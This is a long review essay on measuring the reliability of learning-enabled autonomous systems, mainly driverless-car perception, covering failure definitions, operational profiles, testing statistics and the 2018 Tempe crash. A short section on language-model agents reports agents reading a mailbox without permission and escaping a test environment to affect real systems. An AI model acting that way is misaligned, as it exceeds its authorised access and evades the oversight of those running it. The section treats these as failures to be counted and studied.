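# Open challenges in quantifying the reliability of learning-enabled autonomous systems

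## What reliability means for a system that contains a neural network

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will operate without failure for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. Engineers have estimated it for decades, first for hardware and later for software. Driverless cars, underwater vehicles, robots and software agents raise the problem in a new form because they contain learning-enabled components. These are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A driverless car, for example, typically uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. Regulators, insurers and operators want to know how often such systems will fail, now partly for legal reasons. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN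 News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, describe the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved issue.

To estimate how often a car's pedestrian detector will fail in a way that matters to an insurer, engineers must first define what counts as a failure. Specialists still dispute this choice. One engineer might count every camera frame in which the network misses a person, while another might count only misses that last long enough to delay braking, and their totals could differ by orders of magnitude. The failure rate also depends on where and when the car drives, and on whether it is measured per image, per pedestrian encountered or per mile.

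Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly require every reliability claim about AI to include a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that exposure, the amount of operation during which failures could have occurred, can be measured in miles, task-hours or calls to software tools, and that records of AI failures rarely include it. A count of forty crashes doesn't show whether they occurred over a million miles or a hundred million.

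### From one demand to a year of driving

Engineers mainly use two measures of reliability. For a system that acts on separate occasions, they use the probability of failure on demand, written p below. A demand is one occasion on which the system must respond correctly, such as an encounter with a pedestrian, and p is the chance that a randomly chosen demand from real operation ends in failure. For a system that runs continuously, they use a failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile or per hour. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) advise choosing a unit of exposure for which the chance of failure stays roughly constant. Some systems need both measures. Their example is a nuclear reactor system that controls the plant all the time and also protects it when something goes wrong. A car that keeps its lane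 continuously and brakes for pedestrians occasionally is similar.

If p stays constant and the demands are independent, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters has a miss probability of p = 0.0001 per encounter. A car that meets 50 pedestrians a day has 5,000 encounters in 100 days, so the chance of at least one miss in that time is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%. A fleet of a thousand such cars would average five misses a day. For the same p, the failure rate per mile depends on how often the car meets pedestrians. It averages one miss every 5,000 miles where there are two encounters a mile, and one every ten million miles on a motorway with one encounter every thousand miles.

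Probability applies to a trained network's failures even though the network often returns the same output whenever it receives the same image. Littlewood and Strigini explained why for ordinary software, which is just as deterministic. Nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or which of the untried inputs would cause a failure, so the failures are unpredictable.

The formula depends heavily on independence. Trials are independent and identically distributed when the outcome of one carries no information about the next and all of them come from the same distribution of situations. Successive camera frames, unlike throws of a die, don't meet these conditions. A network might miss a person in 1% of frames from a camera that records 30 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing someone for a whole second would be 0.01^30, which is effectively zero. But if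 the misses come from a few people in dark coats against dark walls, whom the network misses in every frame, the chance is 1 in 100.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating a long stretch of successive inputs to a control system as a single test case, which is a good reason to count encounters rather than frames. Software agents raise the same difficulty. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) restrict their statistical model to tasks that each begin in a fresh session, because an agent that carries memory from step to step breaks the model's assumption.

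### The operational profile and the operational design domain

The same system can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. To capture this, software engineers describe an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs or situations that a system meets in use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carry the idea over to neural networks that classify images. In their definition,

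p = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where x is an image, I(x) equals 1 if the network misclassifies it and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile, here a probability density over all possible images. In words: add up the images on which the network fails, giving each a weight according to how often it turns up.

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night. In a city where 1% of encounters happen at night, p is about 1 in 50,000. In a city where 30% do, p for the same detector is about 1 in 3,300, roughly fifteen times as high.

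Regulators and standards bodies more often ask for the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The draft of the UN rules required manufacturers to describe it, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, mentions restrictions on weather, geography, time of day and type of road. A domain might be "city streets, day or night, no snow", which would include both cities in the example. A design domain defines the conditions a reliability claim covers, but not how often each occurs, so nobody can calculate p from it.

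Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle drives safely inside its operating domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Detection may depend on a learned component, such as one that looks for fog. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that such a detector will make errors too.

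Building an operational profile takes effort even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini report that Musa found 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of the use on one AT&T telephone system, and that he estimated building a profile takes about two person-months on average for a project with ten developers. Engineers can at least list what a telephone system does, but nobody can list all the images that a car's camera may record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a bad profile can in theory push the reliability estimate to any value between 0 and 1.

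### Accuracy, safety and security

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a fixed dataset. It estimates 1 − p only if the dataset is a random sample from the operational profile, and the score alone does not indicate how uncertain the estimate is.

Safety concerns the failures that cause serious harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system can be safe or reliable without being both. A robot that halts every hour may be safe but unreliable, while a vehicle that fails only once in ten years is reliable but unsafe if that failure is driving into a crowd. Assessors can easily account for this difference by counting dangerous failures as a separate class and applying the same statistical methods to them. For a network that reads traffic lights, Dong and colleagues classify mistaking red for green as safety-critical and treat other errors as performance issues.

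Security concerns failures that an adversary provokes. An attacker searches for the worst input, so a profile of ordinary traffic cannot be used to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

### What changes when a component is learned

Testers can compare a conventional program's behaviour with a specification. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define a specification as a set of allowed pairs of input and output. The program fails on an input if the resulting pair is not in the set. For example, if a routine calculates braking distance from speed, a formula gives the correct output for every speed, including those no one has tested.

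A pedestrian detector has no such formula. The National Academies report raises the question "how would one specify that there is a car in an image", and there is no good answer for a system whose input is an array of pixels. Instead of a specification, developers have example images that people have labeled. The labels also serve as the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output was correct, but they cover only the images in the collection, and some are wrong. The examples also don't show which features matter. The report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background, so it would do well on any test set in which the bears stood in snow.

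The contrast is one of degree, because real specifications have gaps, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that deciding whether a conventional program's output is acceptable can take judgement. Developers can also choose how much of a system is learned. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off between symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and are often easier to verify, and learned methods, which typically scale better. Explicit rules are least useful for perceiving the open road.

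To infer how a network will respond to images that lie between labelled examples, an assessor has to assume some smoothness, meaning that an input between two known ones should get a response between theirs. Neural networks can violate this assumption badly. A change too slight for a person to notice may alter the output altogether, and researchers call an image changed in this way an adversarial example. A correct answer on one photograph is therefore weak evidence about a nearly identical one. Stability alone does not make a network reliable either. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" for every image, which is stable but useless. They also argue that the proportion of nearby inputs on which the network goes wrong matters more than whether an adversarial example exists. That is the right emphasis for reliability, which depends on how often failures will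 occur.

The size of the input adds to the difficulty. A colour image of a million pixels consists of three million numbers, and estimating a probability density over such a space is itself a research problem. But if testers can draw demands at random from real operation, the precision of their estimate depends on how many demands they draw and how many end in failure, not on the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem when they say that classical statistical methods would need very large samples because there are so many possible images. Size is a problem when testers cannot sample real operation at random, and have to build the profile themselves or reason from tested images to untested ones.

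Retraining can change every numerical weight in a neural network, so the network may misclassify images it used to classify correctly. A programmer who repairs a conventional program changes a few lines and can often work out which behaviour they affect, although the repair may miss the fault or introduce another. Developers cannot avoid the problem by freezing the network, because new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing on the road. The National Academies report treats a continuous loop of data collection and retraining as a requirement for systems in such settings. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability evidence expires when the model changes. It is harder to determine how much of the evidence expires after a minor update, and they recommend retesting whatever parts the change affects.

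Whether an update worked also needs to be measured. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether Waymo robotaxis still ran school-bus stop signs after a 2025 software recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

Developers test for two purposes, and a result from one kind of testing may be useless for the other. In debug testing, as Frankl and colleagues call it, the tester looks for failures in order to remove their causes, and picks the cases most likely to produce them. In operational testing, the tester draws cases at random from the operational profile and records any failures. Suppose a team collects 1,000 of the hardest images it can find, with children half hidden behind parked cars at dusk, and the detector misses 200. The team has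 learned a good deal about what to fix but almost nothing about p, because it does not know how often such scenes occur.

Removing many faults need not improve reliability much, either. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study by Adams of software in the field, in which about 30% of the faults would each have shown up less than once in 5,000 years of use. Operational testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first. Frankl and colleagues mathematically compared the program's reliability after repair under the two approaches, and found cases in which each was better. But they ranked faults by frequency and ignored their consequences. This is a serious omission for a driverless car, because a team has good reason to look for a rare and lethal fault even if removing it barely changes p.

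Only operational testing directly supports a statistical estimate of the failure probability p, and the estimate should come with a confidence bound. If a detector fails on 10 of 10,000 demands drawn at random from operation, the estimate of p is 0.1%, and the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.17%. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the test with fresh random samples, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than the true p. The bound accounts only for random sampling error, so it will look just as precise if the labels are wrong or the images come from another city.

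For learning-enabled systems, the assumptions behind that calculation are hard to satisfy. People disagree about what counts as a failure of a neural component. The operational profile is seldom known, and test conditions differ from it in ways that are difficult to measure. The failures that matter most are so rare that random testing would seldom produce one, and there is a statistical limit to what even a long run without failures can prove. Assessors can use labelled test data to measure a component against a chosen definition of failure, and simulation to produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Physical trials and records from deployed fleets provide evidence from real conditions, but at a much higher cost per demand. Developers then combine these results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably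 safe for a stated use.

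## What counts as a failure of a neural component

A pedestrian detector has no complete specification against which an assessor could count its failures. People learn the category "pedestrian" partly from examples, and no list of rules captures it. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether the detector should report a child in a pushchair, a man on a scooter or a mannequin in a shop window. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, traced the consequences for ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard assumes that developers can fully specify a component's safety requirements and then check each stage of the design against them.

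Salay and Czarnecki also found that, without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by the standard still apply, when each is weighted by how strongly the standard recommends it. This figure generously assumes that engineers can interpret the network's inner workings.

The labels used in place of a specification can be disputable even when nobody has made a mistake. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) uses recorded drives in which each image is labelled with the steering angle a human driver chose, and that angle wavers even on straight road. A network that steered more smoothly than the driver would be counted as making errors.

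Developers can write partial requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example: no box that the network draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. This is easy to check, but a network that draws no boxes at all would pass, so developers also need requirements about missed people, distance, and so on. According to the guidance, a complete set is very hard to write down. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose that developers start from crash risk and derive, for each driving scenario, how far away the system must detect a pedestrian, how quickly, and with how much uncertainty.

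Another proposal is to treat the test data as the specification. In the version in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), the customer and developer agree on the mix of conditions in the test set and the error rate they will accept in each. In the paper's example, the test data is 60% day and 40% night, and the network must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. If pedestrians are spread in the same proportions, the network may misclassify 12% of them and still meet its specification. Such a requirement applies to the network as a whole, and someone still has to decide whether each misclassification counts as a failure.

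### Frames, tracks, encounters and trips

Even with perfect labels, the count depends on the unit. The same share of missed frames can produce almost no long gaps or a great many, depending on how strongly the misses cluster. Take a detector that processes 10 frames a second and misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of them, and let r be the probability that, having missed someone in one frame, it misses them again in the next. The chance of a wholly blind second, with the person missed in all ten frames, is then

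0.01 × r^9

The table shows four detectors that all miss 1% of frames.

| r | Average run of misses | Chance that a given second is wholly blind | Blind spells of a second or more, per hour with a pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 frame | 10^−20 | effectively none |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 1 in 51,000 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 1 in 260 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 1 in 110 | 3.3 |

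As r approaches 1, the chance of a blind second approaches 1%. The detector in the bottom row has fewer blind spells than the one above it, but its runs of misses last ten times as long on average, so even counting blind spells can be misleading.

Even brief gaps in perception can matter. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested this by deliberately making the vehicle ahead vanish from a car's perception on a highway. Gaps longer than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions came after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. These figures measure how much harm a gap does, not how often gaps occur in ordinary driving.

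An alternative is to count failures per tracked object. Tracking software links detections of the same object from frame to frame, which removes many brief errors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz et al., 2023) used a simulated car whose planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, received only objects tracked for four consecutive frames. A phantom pedestrian lasting three frames would therefore add three errors to a per-frame count but not affect the driving.

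The measured failure rate also depends on the rule for failing a track. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of frames over 100 trips, with 20 pedestrians per trip and each pedestrian in view for 50 frames. The first detector misses 20 people entirely and sees everyone else in every frame, so 1% of its tracks contain a miss. The second misses frames independently, so about 40% of its tracks contain a miss, but almost none contains a full second without a detection. An assessor who fails any track with a missed frame would rate the second detector forty times worse than the first, although the second is almost certainly safer.

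Counting failures per encounter matches the car's task more closely. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a braking episode as an unbroken run of frames in which the labels call for braking, and records a miss if the car never brakes during the episode. This is a usable definition of a demand, but a car that first brakes in the last frame would pass. Adding a deadline for braking would fix this.

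Counting failed trips suits a passenger or an insurer, but it treats a trip with one failure the same as a trip with five, and long trips are more likely to fail than short ones. In the example above, the 20 people whom the first detector always misses could account for anywhere from one to 20 failed trips.

### Four candidate definitions

Computer-vision researchers usually count mismatches with labels as failures. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, counts a detection as correct if its centre lies close enough on the ground plane to the centre of a labelled object of the same class. The benchmark applies four thresholds, from 0.5 to 4 metres, and averages the results. A box 1.5 metres out of place is wrong at two of the four. The rules also leave out objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, and the labels cover only two frames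 a second, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). A 0.4-second disappearance, long enough to cause collisions in the highway experiments, can fall between two labelled frames.

Measuring label mismatch takes little effort and is easy to repeat. The main weakness of this measure is that it largely ignores consequences. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) observe in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that missing a distant parked car, perhaps a few pixels across, lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead.

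Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to check robustness as well, since ordinary test data cannot measure it. They suggest finding how much a given image can be disturbed before the network answers incorrectly. A network violates a robustness property if a disturbance smaller than the agreed limit makes it answer incorrectly. It can violate the property without failing in operation, since it could answer correctly for every image it received in a year even if small disturbances to many of them would have made it answer incorrectly. To turn violations into a failure rate, an assessor would have to know how often such disturbances occur on the road.

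Philion and colleagues instead ask whether an error changes what the car plans to do. They trained a neural planner on recorded drives to predict where a car would go over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. For each scene they run the planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x | labelled objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

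Here x is the car's position at a future moment, p is the planner's probability distribution over positions, and the sum runs over the moments in the planning period. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. Falsely detecting a truck in the car's path gives a high score, which is bad, while falsely detecting pedestrians on the pavement gives a score close to zero if the car is waiting at a red light.

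Philion and colleagues tested the planner-based measure on 75 scenes in which it disagreed with the nuScenes score about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. They asked online workers to judge these scenes, and the workers agreed with the planner-based measure in 79% of 730 responses, although Philion and colleagues admit that some workers may not have understood the task.

Under a definition of failure based on the planner, the detector's failure rate changes when engineers replace the planner, even if the detector stays the same. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only under the same planner. Also, if the planner does not respond to cyclists, no missed cyclist would count as a detector failure.

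A count of changed actions will also include many borderline cases, few of them dangerous, because a small change in the input can change the action. Pham Cong and colleagues used a controller with three actions: keep going, decelerate and brake hard. When they shifted the input by a single pixel, the same detector led to a different action in roughly 1% of frames.

Safety engineers tend to start from the hazard when defining failure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, separates missed pedestrians from "ghost braking", in which the car brakes when no pedestrian is there. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a miss by the hardest braking the car would have needed while the object was missed, and a phantom object by its duration multiplied by the average braking it would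 cause. The average excludes moments when the phantom would cause no braking, but the duration includes them. A phantom that lasts ten seconds but would cause braking in only one of them therefore scores ten times as high as one that lasts only for that second.

Of the four, the hazard-based definition is closest to what insurers and regulators want to know. But it requires a model of what would have happened next, since missing a pedestrian is harmless if the pedestrian waits at the kerb. Hazards are also much rarer than misses, so there are far fewer events to count. Pham Cong and colleagues ran four versions of their perception system through 465 simulated drives each. The versions missed between 0.28 and 0.44 required braking episodes per drive, but each had only two to eight preventable collisions (0.4% to 1.7% of drives). The version with the most collisions had just one more than another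 version that missed braking more often, which is too small a difference to rank the two on collisions alone.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, offer a compromise that works well for networks that output a number. Their example network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft's nose wheel is from the runway centreline. An error in the estimate counts as a failure only if it meets a stated condition, such as exceeding a bound. Engineers can derive the bound from the requirement that the aircraft stay within a permitted offset and not run off the side of the runway. Setting a bound is harder for a pedestrian detector, because failing to detect a person is not an error with a measurable size.

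### Whether offline error predicts driving quality

If errors on recorded data reliably predicted bad driving, the choice of definition would matter less, because assessors could use the one that was easiest to apply. Researchers have tested whether such errors predict bad driving by comparing offline, or open-loop, tests with closed-loop tests. In an offline test, the network receives recorded images, and its outputs do not affect which images come next. In a closed-loop test, its outputs drive a car, usually a simulated one, so an error changes the images that follow.

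Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator, varying the training data, network depth and training method. They compared each network's average squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of 25 navigation trials it completed. Among the better half of the networks, the linear correlation between the two had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them.

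The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recorded data included views from side cameras, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that random errors cancel out, while a steady bias in one direction leads to a crash. That is plausible, but when they added up errors over successive moments to capture such a bias, the sum predicted success no better than absolute error.

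Ul Haq and colleagues tested two publicly available steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 simulated scenarios. They counted a network as passing offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. Each network passed 26 scenarios offline, but in closed loop Autumn passed only 4 and Chauffeur 9. The two tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In every disagreement, the network passed offline but failed in closed loop because small errors accumulated until the car left its lane.

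Every scenario with a large offline error also failed in closed loop. This is weaker evidence of a link for Autumn, which failed 46 of the 50 scenarios overall, so the pattern would arise by chance about 6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for Chauffeur. Schreier and colleagues mention a later replication with improved methods that found a closer link between offline and closed-loop results.

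For object detectors, Schreier and colleagues found a strong link between label mismatch and collisions. They put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and drove 36 routes with each. Average precision, a standard score based on label mismatch, had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight raised it to 0.96. Measures of how far the detector's errors shifted the planned path had weaker correlations, 0.77 and 0.65, which is some evidence against the planner-based definition. However, they used only one planner and did not test Philion and colleagues' measure.

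Two features of the design probably helped the offline scores. Half of the detectors were only half-trained, which widened the range of quality. The researchers also computed the scores on logs of the same drives in which they counted collisions, so the detectors faced the same situations in both tests. A developer using someone else's recordings would not have that advantage.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for complete driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned four-second path against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive lets the system drive in the CARLA simulator. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no clear relation to Bench2Drive's closed-loop score (rank correlation of −0.36). NAVSIM's combined score, which includes collisions, leaving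 the road and progress, predicted the closed-loop score much better across eight systems (0.90). Its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route.

The weak result for collisions has at least two benign explanations. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on that component, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The closed-loop score also has its own definition of failure, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is 0.60, so a car that hits one and finishes the route scores higher (60) than a car that stops safely halfway (50).

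SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked fifth in closed-loop evaluation. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the scoring protocol used for these eight results records slow driving separately.

*iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one driving model and found that those with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. It attributes this to the fact that vehicles in a recording don't react to the car under test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that offline tests often penalise valid alternatives, such as waiting where the human driver went ahead. According to the survey, closed-loop tests are also imperfect, because their results depend on the simulator's physics and on the software that turns a planned path into steering.

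Offline error is therefore a reasonable way to choose between detectors but a poor way to judge a network that steers. An engineer cannot convert it into a probability of failure in either case. Even a correlation of 0.9 with collisions only helps to predict which detector will have more collisions, and all of these comparisons took place in simulators.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily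 into the car's path.

The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

How many times the neural component failed depends on how failure is defined. Perception worked for most of those five seconds if a detection only has to be in the right place, but it failed from the first detection to the last if the class must also be right. The wrong classes did so much harm because of how another part of the software handled them. A tracker that kept her positions through each change of class might have predicted her path from the same outputs. The delay before braking was a deliberate design choice. The investigators also found that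 the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so in that respect the software worked as designed.

The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and that contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers. Few assessors would dispute counting the crash as one failure of the whole operation. For the classifier alone, the count could be one failed encounter, dozens of failed frames, or zero if the definition of failure ignores which class the object was assigned.

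### Agents, unsound reasoning and abstention

A software agent built on a language model can reach a correct result by improper means. For example, a company might ask an agent for a customer's outstanding balance, and the agent might find the correct figure by opening a mailbox it had no permission to read. A test that checks only the answer would count this as a success.

Pan and colleagues, who list the lack of an agreed failure definition among the main challenges for AI reliability, sort failures into four levels.

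| Level | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or a tool | A wrong prediction, an invented reference |
| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of planning, acting and checking | Choosing the wrong tool, skipping a check, retrying without limit |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's actions go beyond what it may do | Unauthorised access, dishonesty, a breach of privacy |
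| 4. Network and governance | The arrangement of several agents, or their oversight | Agents built on the same model failing together |

The mailbox case belongs to level 3. The scheme is useful for finding causes but less useful for counting failures, because one incident can involve several levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a way out of its test environment (level 1), carried on past the intended boundary (level 2) and affected real systems (level 3), while the people running the test supervised it poorly (level 4). Counting each level separately would record one incident as four, so an assessor should count incidents before labelling them by level.

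Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. There is a good argument for this, since an agent that was right by luck may well be wrong next time. But as they acknowledge, the reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced its answer. Judging whether the reasoning is sound also requires a further test oracle, human or automated, which will also make mistakes. Unauthorised actions are much easier to count, because an assessor can find them in a log of the agent's tool calls.

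They count abstention as a success when the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, and stops or refers the matter to a person. If every abstention were a success, an agent that refused every task would count as perfectly reliable. Applying the condition requires somebody to decide whether each refusal was justified.

The treatment of abstentions can have a large effect on the failure rate. If an agent completes 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 80, its failure rate is 2% if abstentions count as successes, 10% if they count as failures and 2.2% if they are left out of the total. Companies that test driverless cars must similarly decide how to count disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. It is safest to report correct results, errors and abstentions separately, because the consequences of abstaining vary widely. An office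 worker can finish an abandoned task the next morning, but a car that stops in a tunnel creates a new hazard.

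## How much failure-free operation can prove

Suppose an assessor has fixed a definition of failure, and a system then handles n demands without failing. The assessor can rule out values of the failure probability p that would have made this result unlikely. But p may still be above zero, because a system that fails once in a million demands will usually get through the first thousand without failing.

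If the demands are independent and p is constant, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below a limit p, the assessor needs a record so long that a system exactly at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the required number of demands is

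n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For example, showing that a pedestrian detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The multiplier of 3 rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 for 50%. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% requirement rises to about 4.7/p.

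The 95% describes the test, so a system that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough. That chance also depends on what the assessor knew about the system beforehand.

### Road deaths and 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this bound to driverless cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a demand, p is 1.09 × 10^−8, and the cars would have to drive 3/p, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, though commercial fleets have since driven far more.

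Many good cars would fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without causing a death. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance. A car twice as safe would still have a 78% chance of causing at least one, and a car ten times as safe would have a 26% chance.

Showing that a car is slightly better than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock considered a car with a fatality rate 20% below the human one. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by chance by about 6.6 (its square root) in either direction, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. In 275 million miles, the expected counts are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. The gap grows in proportion to the mileage, but the random variation grows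 only with the square root of the mileage, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed.

Even after 5 billion miles, the car would have only a 50% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, it takes 215 billion miles. These totals are based on a fixed, exactly known human fatality rate, although that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

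### One failure in a billion

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^−9. A system at that limit fails once in 10^10 hours on average. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. However, a single failure is weak evidence of the failure rate. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

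Such requirements are not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate for a system with 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Developers repair software as they test it, so its failure rate should fall. Engineers fit a statistical model, called a reliability growth model, to the record of failures and repairs to estimate the current failure rate and predict how it will change. If the trend were dependable, developers might be able to claim a very low rate without testing long enough to observe it.

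Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. In the fitted trend, each repair cut it about fourfold. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability below 2.8 × 10^−15 per input to meet the ten-hour requirement. At that rate, reaching it would take 23 repairs.

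But developers can only repair a bug after finding it, and the 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so testers would wait about 340,000 years for it to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also generously assumes that a trend observed over a roughly thousandfold drop in failure probability would continue over a further hundred-billionfold drop.

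Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability. After 40 failures of one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 71 times. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. A bad repair may also make the system worse, with no limit on how much.

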